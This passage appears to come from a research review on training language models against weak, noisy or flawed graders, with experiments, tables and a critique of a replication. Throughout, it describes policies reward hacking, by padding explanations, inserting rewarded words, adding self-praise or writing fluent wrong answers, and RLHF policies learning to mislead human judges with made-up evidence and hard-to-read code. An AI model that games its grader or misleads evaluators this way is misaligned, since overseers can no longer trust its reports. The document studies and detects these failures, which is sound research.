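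The experiment does not show what happens when the policy is more capable than its grader. GPT-4o-mini is weak compared with the panel, but nobody tested whether it answers the questions worse than the policies do, and it is probably better at them than the 7-billion-parameter model. It is also less weak when measured against the verdicts of medical and science experts. On a measure that averages performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts, it scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both, about the same as the panel's members. The experts had judged answers from older GPT-4 models, not the policies' answers.

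### What a better grader can't repair

A better grader applies a rubric more accurately, but it still rewards only what the rubric mentions. "Strong Policies Trained Against Weak Reward Models" compares the original medical model with the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it judged without them. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness from 4.6 to 5.6, but it lowered factual correctness from 4.9 to 4.0, conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8, and overall quality from 4.9 to 3.9.

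The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depends on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing every way it could mislead. The policy's answers nearly tripled in length and contained more incorrect claims. The researchers note that this evidence is correlational, since they didn't retrain with a rebalanced rubric.

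However, the comparison without rubrics wasn't neutral about length. Its judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. HealthBench has the opposite slant, because about 76% of its weight also rewards the presence of something. A policy could therefore score higher on HealthBench while getting worse by the rubric-free judges' standards.

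### Over-crediting with an exact true reward

The panel's verdicts are themselves a proxy for the true reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using a task in which a program can compute the true reward. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request by an AI agent based on ten features, such as the user's role and the type of login. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so the program can check them all. For each decision, it finds every minimal set of features that settles the outcome whatever the values of the others.

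The policy, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion parameters and writes a short explanation of each decision. Apart from penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision, its true reward is

true reward = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

where P is the share of the cited features that matter to the decision and R is the share of a sufficient set that the explanation cites. The researchers then trained the policy against graders that were each wrong in a single known way. All but one were programs, so their ability can't be compared with the policy's. The exception used Claude Haiku, a more capable model, to read which features an explanation cites. The policy's true reward before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

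| Grader | True reward after 150 steps |
|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only R | 0.692 |
| Checks only the word "allow" or "block" | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Treats some features as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Has Claude Haiku read the citations | 0.865 |

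The grader that checks only whether the cited features settle the decision can't detect padding, because adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. One late explanation cited eight features, only three of which mattered. P was 3/8 and R was 1, so the true reward was 0.55, but the grader gave it 1.00. In one run, the grader's average score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The number of cited features rose from about 6 to 7.5, but the explanations became slightly shorter, so a developer watching only for long answers would have missed the problem. Training against the grader that checks only R led to the same padding, and that grader's score reached 0.974.

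The grader that checks only one word failed differently. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and each answer counts as good or bad relative to the average reward of the eight. Nearly every answer contained the right word and got a reward of 1, so 137 of the 150 steps taught the policy nothing. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how often AI judges give identical rewards to pairs of answers within a group.

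The same comparison within groups explains why some badly wrong graders did little or no harm. Suppose two answers have true rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, and the grader scores them 0.5 and 0.2. Both scores are 0.4 too low, but the better answer is still 0.3 ahead, so the policy gets the same training signal. The grader with a missing rule scored the finished policies 0.3 to 0.4 too low, yet their true reward ended close to that of policies trained on exact rewards.

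### Predicting the damage before training

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that a grader's error rate at the start of training is a poor guide to whether its errors will matter. They trained policies of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimals, using a checking program with planted errors as the grader. Because this program had the right answers, it makes no sense to ask whether it or the policy was more capable.

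When the program marked correct answers in a common format as wrong, the policy stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. Accepting wrong answers did lasting harm, though. When the program accepted answers that were only close to correct, it was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50, and improvement stalled below the level reached with clean training.

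Two other versions of the program accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with it, kept working mostly correctly, and again stalled. When the word was "python", the policy began writing code-like text followed by a made-up result, and its true accuracy fell to near zero. The word itself didn't cause the drop; the policy had learned it together with a bad way of doing arithmetic.

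Egashira and colleagues report that collapse can occur even when the program accepts very few wrong answers at the start. They also found that errors favoring one side of the correct answer could cause collapse, while symmetric errors caused only a plateau, despite a higher error rate. One-sided errors presumably reward the policy for moving its answers away from the correct one.

Arunkumar and colleagues propose measuring how often a grader ranks answers wrongly. Before training, they wrote six kinds of explanation for each of 60 situations, including accurate ones, partial ones and ones padded with every feature. Among pairs of explanations with different true rewards, they measured how often the grader preferred the worse one, counting a tie as half, and they call this share the selection error. They also recorded whether the grader's scores were too high or too low on average.

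In the audit that they used to predict damage, selection error was 0.21 for the grader that missed padding, 0.45 for the one that checked only a single word, and 0.09 for Claude Haiku. They fitted the results of their 13 runs with imperfect graders to a simple formula:

damage ≈ b × selection error × share of training steps that taught something

Damage is the true reward lost compared with training on exact rewards. The multiplier b was 1.81 for graders that over-credit and 0.77 for graders that under-credit. In one of the padding runs, the policy learned something from about 55% of the steps, so the predicted damage was 1.81 × 0.21 × 0.55, or about 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.20.

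The same amount of misranking therefore did about 2.3 times as much damage when the grader was too generous as when it was too harsh. Arunkumar and colleagues explain that a generous grader rewards a bad habit that the policy can adopt, while a harsh one mostly fails to credit good work. They advise developers who have to choose between the two errors to make the grader too harsh. Harsh graders didn't always do less total damage, though. The grader that misread features 15% of the time under-credited answers on average and did about 0.2 in damage, as much as the grader that missed padding. It misranked answers about as often, and every training step with it still moved the policy.

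The formula's constants did not hold up in a second implementation. Padding damage was positive in all ten runs, but it ranged from 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.22, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. Damage from the same flawed grader did rise from 0.017 to 0.087 when they gave Phi-3.5-mini more fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so that it explained decisions better. A weaker policy may be unable to exploit a flaw, although a stronger Qwen model did not suffer more damage than the standard one.

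An audit also catches only the errors that its test answers expose. Arunkumar and colleagues included padded explanations in theirs, and the policies did learn to write these. A developer auditing the arithmetic checker would have had no obvious reason to try answers containing the word "python".

### Which flaws a policy discovers

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a grader to study how quickly a policy finds them. They trained Qwen3-4B against a more capable grader, Qwen3.5-27B. The reward was the grader's ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. They tested each feature on instruction-following prompts from VerInstruct and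 health prompts from HealthBench.

The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. The researchers counted hacking as having started once the bonus was noticeably raising rewards and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They compared this starting point with the odds ratio of the feature appearing in good versus bad answers during the first 60 steps, where a ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers.

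| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each set of prompts, hacking began later for features with lower ratios. This may be because training reinforces good answers and any feature that tends to appear in them, so the policy writes the feature more often and earns the bonus more often. Features that mostly appear in bad answers aren't reinforced in this way. The pattern comes from six runs with one policy model.

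Once hacking began, the feature usually spread quickly. The exception was the layout, which Qwen3-4B could produce on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable policy might have learned the layout sooner, which is one way greater capability could help a policy exploit a flawed grader. Hacking could also cause a large drop in performance. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

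The researchers also used the planted biases to test detectors for reward hacking. They built an AI agent that reads the training logs without seeing which part of the reward is the bonus. The agent found the hacking in all six runs, usually close to the step where it began. Simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed it in three.

A policy can't exploit a flaw it never encounters. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), researchers trained policies against AI judges and tried to predict which flaws the policies would exploit from their exposure to those flaws before training. As a check, they built a judge that accepted any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. One policy began exploiting this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. A policy not seeded with the flaw produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 samples and never exploited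 it. In the theory of KL penalties, answers this rare have a very low starting probability q.

### Policies more capable than their graders

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the clearest test of a policy stronger than its grader. It used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed fixed throughout training. The researchers also had the judge solve the problems to compare its ability with the policy's. The policy started slightly below the judge's level and soon passed it.

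They measured reward hacking as a fall in the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Hacking was less severe when two copies of the policy argued against each other in front of the judge.

But a falling correlation isn't always a sign of hacking. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones throughout training. If half of the policy's answers are correct, the correlation is 0.70. If the policy improves until 90% are correct, the correlation falls to 0.56, even though the judge is no worse. Telling hacking from improvement requires knowing the policy's accuracy and the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers.

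In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) asks whether judge hacking depends on the gap between policy and judge or only on the judge's quality. The paper quotes a claim that hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy." Wang paired policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with judges of 0.6 to 8 billion on school math problems, without showing the judges the correct answers. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the policy.

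No pairing of policy and judge raised average accuracy on unseen problems by more than 4 points. Training the smaller policy against a 3-billion-parameter judge raised the share of its answers that were accepted from 57% to 91%, but its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Many of the wrong answers that judges accepted were fluent solutions with one mistake. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Training on correct rewards raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller one no detectable gain, so only the larger policy's lack of progress can clearly be attributed to the judges.

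A judge further ahead of its policy can be easier to fool. The 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of the 0.5-billion policy than a 7-billion judge was of the 1.5-billion policy, but its policy fooled it much sooner. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose halfway from its starting value to 100% after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion judge. Across the pairings, judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones before training were harder to fool in the long run. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the effect of this initial ability from that of the gap between judge and policy.

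In the twelfth pairing, the judge was Qwen3-0.6B, which had 0.39 times as many parameters as the policy and solved 58.5% of the problems, compared with the policy's 61%. Late in training, this judge accepted 99% of the policy's wrong answers, but a judge as large as the policy accepted 98%. Wang therefore found no evidence that being smaller made the judge easier to fool, but notes that this pairing is not a clean test, because the judge came from a different model family and was about as good at the problems as the policy.

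Whether a small grader reasons before giving its verdict may also matter. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against judges that answered directly showed severe reward hacking when GPT-OSS-120B assessed them. When judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters reasoned first, GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the policies rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Raychev and colleagues found the reverse for short stories, where graders that answered directly usually trained the higher-rated policy.

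Some methods can also work with a grader no more capable than the policy. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model with itself as the judge, on four benchmarks in medicine, science and research questions. The model did nearly as well as it did with larger judges, including one of 30 billion parameters. The method turns each judgment into more detailed rewards than a single score, so the result may not carry over to ordinary training on a judge's verdicts.

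## Cases where weak or faulty rewards still improve the policy

Some policies improve even when the reward is noisy, random or from a weaker model. Whether this is encouraging for weak supervision depends on why the policy didn't exploit the reward's errors. In several experiments, correct answers prevented it from doing so, but a developer who can't judge the policy's work may not have those answers.

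### Few problems, wrong answer keys and self-made rewards

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on math, science and graph problems. The grader was a program that compared each final answer with an answer key and gave a reward of 1 or 0, so its ability can't be compared with the policy's. Each model trained only on problems it had solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so it could already write a correct answer to every training problem, and training only had to make correct answers more common.

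Training on eight problems was enough to improve some models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose pretraining included an extra trillion tokens of math, gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, before its training reward leveled off at step 302. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had gained 10.8 points when its reward leveled off at step 55, and its MATH-500 score never rose higher.

The researchers corrupted the answer key by replacing the right answer to some problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of the key wrong, most policies did about as well as with a clean key. The Qwen models still improved on math and science with 70% of it wrong. Llama got worse results once at least 50% was wrong, as did Qwen on graph problems. Llama's training reward on math rose almost identically regardless of how much of the key was wrong, so it learned wrong answers about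 as easily as right ones.

Wrong entries in an answer key do some damage, although a policy probably can't exploit them with a single habit, since each affects only one problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes an experiment in which Zhu and Kang built a key from a model's wrong answers. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was meant to be wrong, though 16.4% of those answers turned out to be correct.

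Rahman and colleagues looked for a property that separates the two kinds of model before reinforcement learning starts. Variety didn't explain the difference, since Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's. They then had an AI judge rate whether the written reasoning supported the final answer. On math, many of Llama's correct answers came after reasoning that didn't justify them, which suggests memorization.

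The researchers prepared Llama-3.2-3B in several ways before reinforcement learning. Some versions received further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of math text. The researchers also fine-tuned each version on 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning traces or final solutions only. The version with both the extra pretraining and the reasoning traces improved most under all three kinds of weak supervision. Traces without the extra pretraining gave modest gains when training used only eight problems or a self-made reward, but none when the answer key was 70% wrong. The standard instruction-tuned Llama didn't improve in any setting.

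The researchers had kept only traces that reached the correct answer. The weak reward therefore worked on a policy that had already learned from good supervision in the same subject.

Some self-made rewards use no answer key, so the policy grades itself. In majority voting, the policy answers a problem many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. In self-certainty, the reward is higher when the model is more confident in its output. Only the math-specialized Qwen models improved under majority voting, though Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while before collapsing after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Training with self-certainty collapsed in every setting.

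Majority voting can assign mostly correct rewards even when it picks the wrong answer. Suppose a policy gives 64 answers to a problem, all wrong, and the most common one appears 10 times. The vote rewards those 10 answers but correctly withholds reward from the other 54, so 84% of the rewards are right. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. The errors matter more as training continues because the policy gives the rewarded wrong answer more often. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the proxy reward kept rising.

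Short training on a small set of problems can help where longer training fails. According to Gupta and Joshi, majority voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a math competition, while every self-made reward in a larger study had collapsed by roughly 1,000 steps. An average score can also hide damage. In another experiment, with results pooled over three models, the policies lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve 0.7%, but accuracy stayed flat or rose because they solved the rest more consistently.

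A small amount of outside checking prevents much of this. When the majority answer earned a reward only if a formal proof checker confirmed it, three models had about the same average scores across nine benchmarks as with correct rewards (for example, 35.40 against 35.56).

### Random rewards

If a model already has the skill, training can raise its score even when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi report that when Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

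On average, a random reward favors no answer over another, so the gain has to come from the training algorithm or the base model. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can push a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11%, to 1, so it never reaches the upper limit. It can fall past the lower limit, 0.72, where a bad score no longer pushes it down but a good score still pushes it up. Over many random scores, tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely. Shao and colleagues argue that this strengthened Qwen's existing tendency to reason in the style of computer code.

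*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. According to Gupta and Joshi, its researchers found the clipping effect too small to carry a signal and saw gains in models outside the Qwen family. They attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model, and say that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. That alone can raise accuracy. If a model answers a problem correctly 60% of the time, making its most common answer more common pushes its accuracy on that problem toward 100%, whatever the reward.

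Others suspect that the model had seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found little or no benefit for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen could reconstruct the rest of a problem from the first 60% of its text for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On a benchmark free of this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The researchers add that the base model's starting score was probably too low because the official chat format made it perform worse, so part of the gain may come from the model adjusting to an unfamiliar format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on uninformative rewards switches the model from general reasoning to retrieving memorized answers.

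These explanations can all be partly right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the idea that random rewards bring out existing skill. In its experiments, models received coin-toss rewards on prompts of random tokens, with or without an instruction to solve a math problem, and the two conditions ended with sharply different accuracy. The paper concludes that the prompt can elicit useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

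A random reward can't teach the policy to exploit a grader, because no behavior earns more than another. But if a random reward would have produced the same gain, a developer can't credit that gain to a weak grader. Gupta and Joshi recommend including a random-reward run as a baseline and testing on problems newer than the model. They warn that contamination threatens every result for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, including some from Rahman and colleagues.

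### False acceptances and false rejections

Between a random reward and an exact one, the useful quantity is how much more often the grader rewards correct answers than wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi write it as

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

A grader that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 50% of correct ones gives correct answers an average reward of 0.5 and wrong ones 0.1. The difference, J, is 0.4. If the grader's errors are random, training should in theory still work, at a speed proportional to J. The policy learns nothing when J is 0 and learns to give wrong answers when J is negative.

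A grader that accepts 50% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones also has a J of 0.4, so it is equally good by this measure, but it was worse in practice. When Rad and colleagues trained policies to write code with randomly flipped verdicts, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same J. One likely reason is that wrong answers are common early in training. If 10 of 100 answers are correct, the stricter grader accepts 5 correct and 9 wrong answers, so 36% of the rewarded answers are correct. The more lenient one accepts 9 correct and 45 wrong answers, so only 17% are.

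The table gives some of the results that Gupta and Joshi collected, from Lv, Rad and Xu and their respective colleagues.

| Task | Errors in the reward | Score with clean reward | Score with faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen2.5-7B | Verdicts flipped on 40% of questions | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| Writing code | J = 0.3, mostly false rejections | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| Writing code | J = 0.3, mostly false acceptances | 20.8 | 14.6 |
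| Reasoning | A checking program's own false rejections | 54.5 | 51.8 |

Other experiments found much less tolerance for wrong verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when verdicts were flipped on 30% of questions, although J was 0.4. Flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points in one experiment, while flipping the verdicts on up to 15% of whole groups of answers lowered them by no more than 2. El Mansouri and colleagues, who used a KL penalty and no clipping, saw losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model. Some researchers advise developers to avoid false acceptances above all, while others advise them to maximize J.

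Real graders differ in which errors they make. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. An AI verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. If the errors were random, a policy could still learn well from the AI verifier. But graders that accept wrong answers usually accept particular kinds, which a policy can learn to write, so J no longer predicts how well the policy learns.

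Rewarding wrong answers is harmless when the policy can't or won't reproduce them. In Zhang's experiment, incomplete tests for computer programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.2 points. The share of reward from wrong programs didn't grow over 800 steps. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, a policy didn't learn to use a word that earned the reward only half the time, because the word's advantage over ordinary answers was too small.

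The evidence on noise comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and the policies rarely exceed 32 billion parameters. Many of the experiments also create noise by randomly corrupting a correct answer key. A weak supervisor's mistakes are less likely to be random, and its J and the direction of its errors are hard to measure without correct answers.

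### Graders trained on easy problems

A supervisor who can't judge hard problems may still judge easy ones well. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) assumed that people label easy problems reliably, trained graders on those labels, and then used the graders on harder problems. Some graders learned to judge whether the final answer was right, and others whether each step was right. The researchers used them to pick the best of several answers or to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, where a step-by-step grader can guide the policy through a long solution.

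This differs from most weak-to-strong training because the labels are correct. The grader is weak only because its training didn't cover the problems the policy has to solve. If mistakes on hard problems resemble mistakes on easy ones, the grader can detect them, and the policy has few grader errors to exploit. Sun and colleagues report that the approach helped models generalize to harder problems.

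Later work on other graders is a reason for caution. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhou and colleagues tested a verifier that had no reference answers. It wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers the verifier caught fell from 68% to 17%.

Graders that score each step can also be easy to exploit. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against one, and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when they rephrased the policy's answers, so that part of the gain came from wording. When Agrawal, Liu and Huang used a step grader as the reward for whole answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on school math problems fell from 71% to 31%. They avoided this by using the step grader only when every attempt at a problem had failed an exact check,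 so most of the training still relied on exact answers.

### A weak model's change as a reward

Zhu and colleagues' method of matching a weak model's shift worked beyond summaries with a length target. A 1.5-billion-parameter chat model improved from 2.4% to 4.0% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures how often a model's replies win comparisons. Transferring this small shift to a 7-billion-parameter model raised its win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%, while ordinary direct preference optimization on the same kind of data left it at 39.3%. Zhu and colleagues say they can't explain why the strong model amplifies the shift. Training on fixed data gives the strong model little opportunity to search for the weak model's errors.

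Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, bring the idea closer to reinforcement learning. They first train a small model with rewards from exact answer checks. Then a larger model writes its own answers, and each token earns

reward = log(small model's probability after training ÷ its probability before training)

With a KL penalty of strength α, the tilting formula gives the ideal result:

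new probability ∝ starting probability × (small model's probability after ÷ before)^(1/α)

Suppose training raised the small model's probability of taking a useful step from 20% to 40%, and the larger model already takes that step 60% of the time. With α at 1, the larger model's weight for the step becomes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and its weight for everything else becomes 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. It therefore takes the step 1.2 / 1.5 = 80% of the time. If it had imitated the small model, it would have dropped to 40%.

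In the experiments, R1-Distill-7B started at 56.7% on AIME 2024, above the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model's 51.3%. Imitating the small model lowered its score to roughly 50%, but learning from how training had changed the small model raised it to 63.1%. Qwen3-4B, which also started above the small model, improved from 72.5% to 77.6%. The transfer took about 4 hours on 8 GPUs.

This reward can also mislead a policy. If the penalty is too weak, the larger model drifts toward text that both versions of the small model find improbable, where the ratio of their probabilities is large but meaningless. Feng and colleagues found that a higher reward didn't reliably mean higher accuracy and that the best penalty differed between pairs of models. Training on longer answers moved the policy further in the direction the small model had changed, but after 40 steps it scored 45.6%, compared with 48.8%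 with shorter answers. Their method therefore uses short answers and adjusts the penalty during training, raising it when the average reward is positive. The policy improved by moving a limited distance toward a reward that was originally based on exact answers.

An independent test in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) was less favorable to Feng and colleagues' method. It used 4-billion-parameter models to guide 8-billion-parameter ones. The method averaged 37.8% on three tasks, compared with 45.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning with exact answer checks. Park and colleagues kept the method's original settings, although they note that it is sensitive to the strength of the transferred change. Their larger models also started well below the trained smaller ones, unlike the two larger models above.

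Park and colleagues use the small model's change only to adjust an update that comes from exact checks. If g is the update that the checks call for and d is the direction of the small model's change, the new update is

g + λ × (g · d) × d

For example, if g is (3, 4), d points along the first axis and λ is 0.5, the update becomes (4.5, 4). If g is (−3, 4), it becomes (−4.5, 4), so the method also strengthens moves away from the small model when the checks reward them. The method averaged 60.8% on the same three tasks. On a set of logic puzzles, a small model that solved 29% of them helped a larger one reach about 88%. When the checks give every answer the same reward, g is zero and there is nothing to amplify, so the small model can't introduce a separate goal.

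### Weak models as critics

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, ask the weak model for criticism instead of a score. A critic may be able to notice a missing case without knowing the answer. Each round of training has these steps:

1. The strong model answers a question.
2. The weak model writes a critique of the answer.
3. The strong model revises its answer using the critique.
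4. A filter keeps the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
5. The strong model learns to give each next token, without seeing the critique, the probability it would give after reading it.

A 14-billion-parameter model with a 3.8-billion-parameter critic improved from 61.6% to 68.7% on a test of following instructions. The gain was smaller on hard science questions, where a 1.7-billion-parameter model critiqued a 4-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% in the sixth of ten rounds, then fell to 39.3% by the last. The test had only 121 questions, so the peak gain was about five questions, and choosing the best round on the same test overstates it.

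The weak model doesn't set the reward, so the strong model can't earn one by persuading it. But the filter checks whether revised answers are correct, and Jin and colleagues propose the method for tasks that may lack reliable labels. Without that check, misleading critiques would get through. When the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned right answers into wrong ones, the 14-billion-parameter model found a correct answer to 83.3% of science questions within 16 tries, compared with 83.8% with no critic.

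## Evidence from human graders and released systems

Most graders in the experiments so far were programs or models. Researchers who study human graders need tasks with known correct answers, because otherwise they can't tell a better answer from a more convincing one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic study of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. This study is separate from the project with Claude agents by Wen, Qiu and colleagues.

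### People with three to ten minutes

The study used policies with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In question answering, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, and several readers without time limits had determined the correct answers. In programming, the policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (automatic checks that each run the program on one input). Problems had 34 tests on average.

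No person graded the policy during training. The researchers used three automatic graders in separate runs:

- a reward model fitted to people's judgments of answers and arguments on this task
- a reward model fitted to 38,716 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies
- for programs, a check that gave a reward if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests

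The two-test check was meant to imitate human judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two judges.

People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes per answer and could write tests and run the code. The judges earned more for correct verdicts. The time limit made them weak, since reading a whole story would take about 15 minutes. They were not less capable than the policy in general, as people had set the correct answers.

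| Grader in training | Rise in human approval | Wrong human verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| General reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The policies' true accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only the roughly 100 questions in each setting that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. In the first setting, people ended up less accurate than if they had guessed between the two answers.

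Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained. They had not become careless, since on programs they spent slightly longer than before (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The judges' comments suggest why. Both versions of the question-answering policy made up evidence, but the trained version's was more believable, and its arguments no longer switched sides halfway through. The trained programming policy wrote tangled code with few helper functions, so judges gave up reading it and relied on their own tests, which it often passed. One such program passed 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests. The untrained policy's program for the same problem was easy to read and passed 58.3%, but it failed the judge's first test. The trained policy never saw the judges' tests in training, so it had learned to write programs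 that pass simple tests in general.

As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained policies on correct verdicts. These policies' accuracy rose, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the effect.

They also tried to catch the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had been nearly perfect at spotting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but on the policy trained against the two simple tests, the probe did little better than chance.

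### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code and reran one of its three settings, the one with the general reward model. They published their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts. A second version, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers.

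They found that the code cut each story off after about 480 tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from what remained. Both reward models received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, with none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had almost no way to check it. In terms of the earlier measure J, the grader rewarded correct answers hardly more often than wrong ones. In the rerun of the original setup, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

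The critics then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the proxy reward. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

That last run also weakens part of the critique. Chandna and colleagues blame the missing text for all of the reward hacking, which they define as proxy reward rising while accuracy falls. But accuracy no longer fell in that run, even with the cuts restored, so the change of model or the added reasoning must account for some of the difference. They had the computing budget for only a few runs and didn't separate the effects of these two changes.

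They also did not repeat the human study. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong, and nobody has measured whether it did.

The programming result has held up better. The experiment cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. In their reply, the original researchers say that cutting inputs is common in popular training software. They also say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

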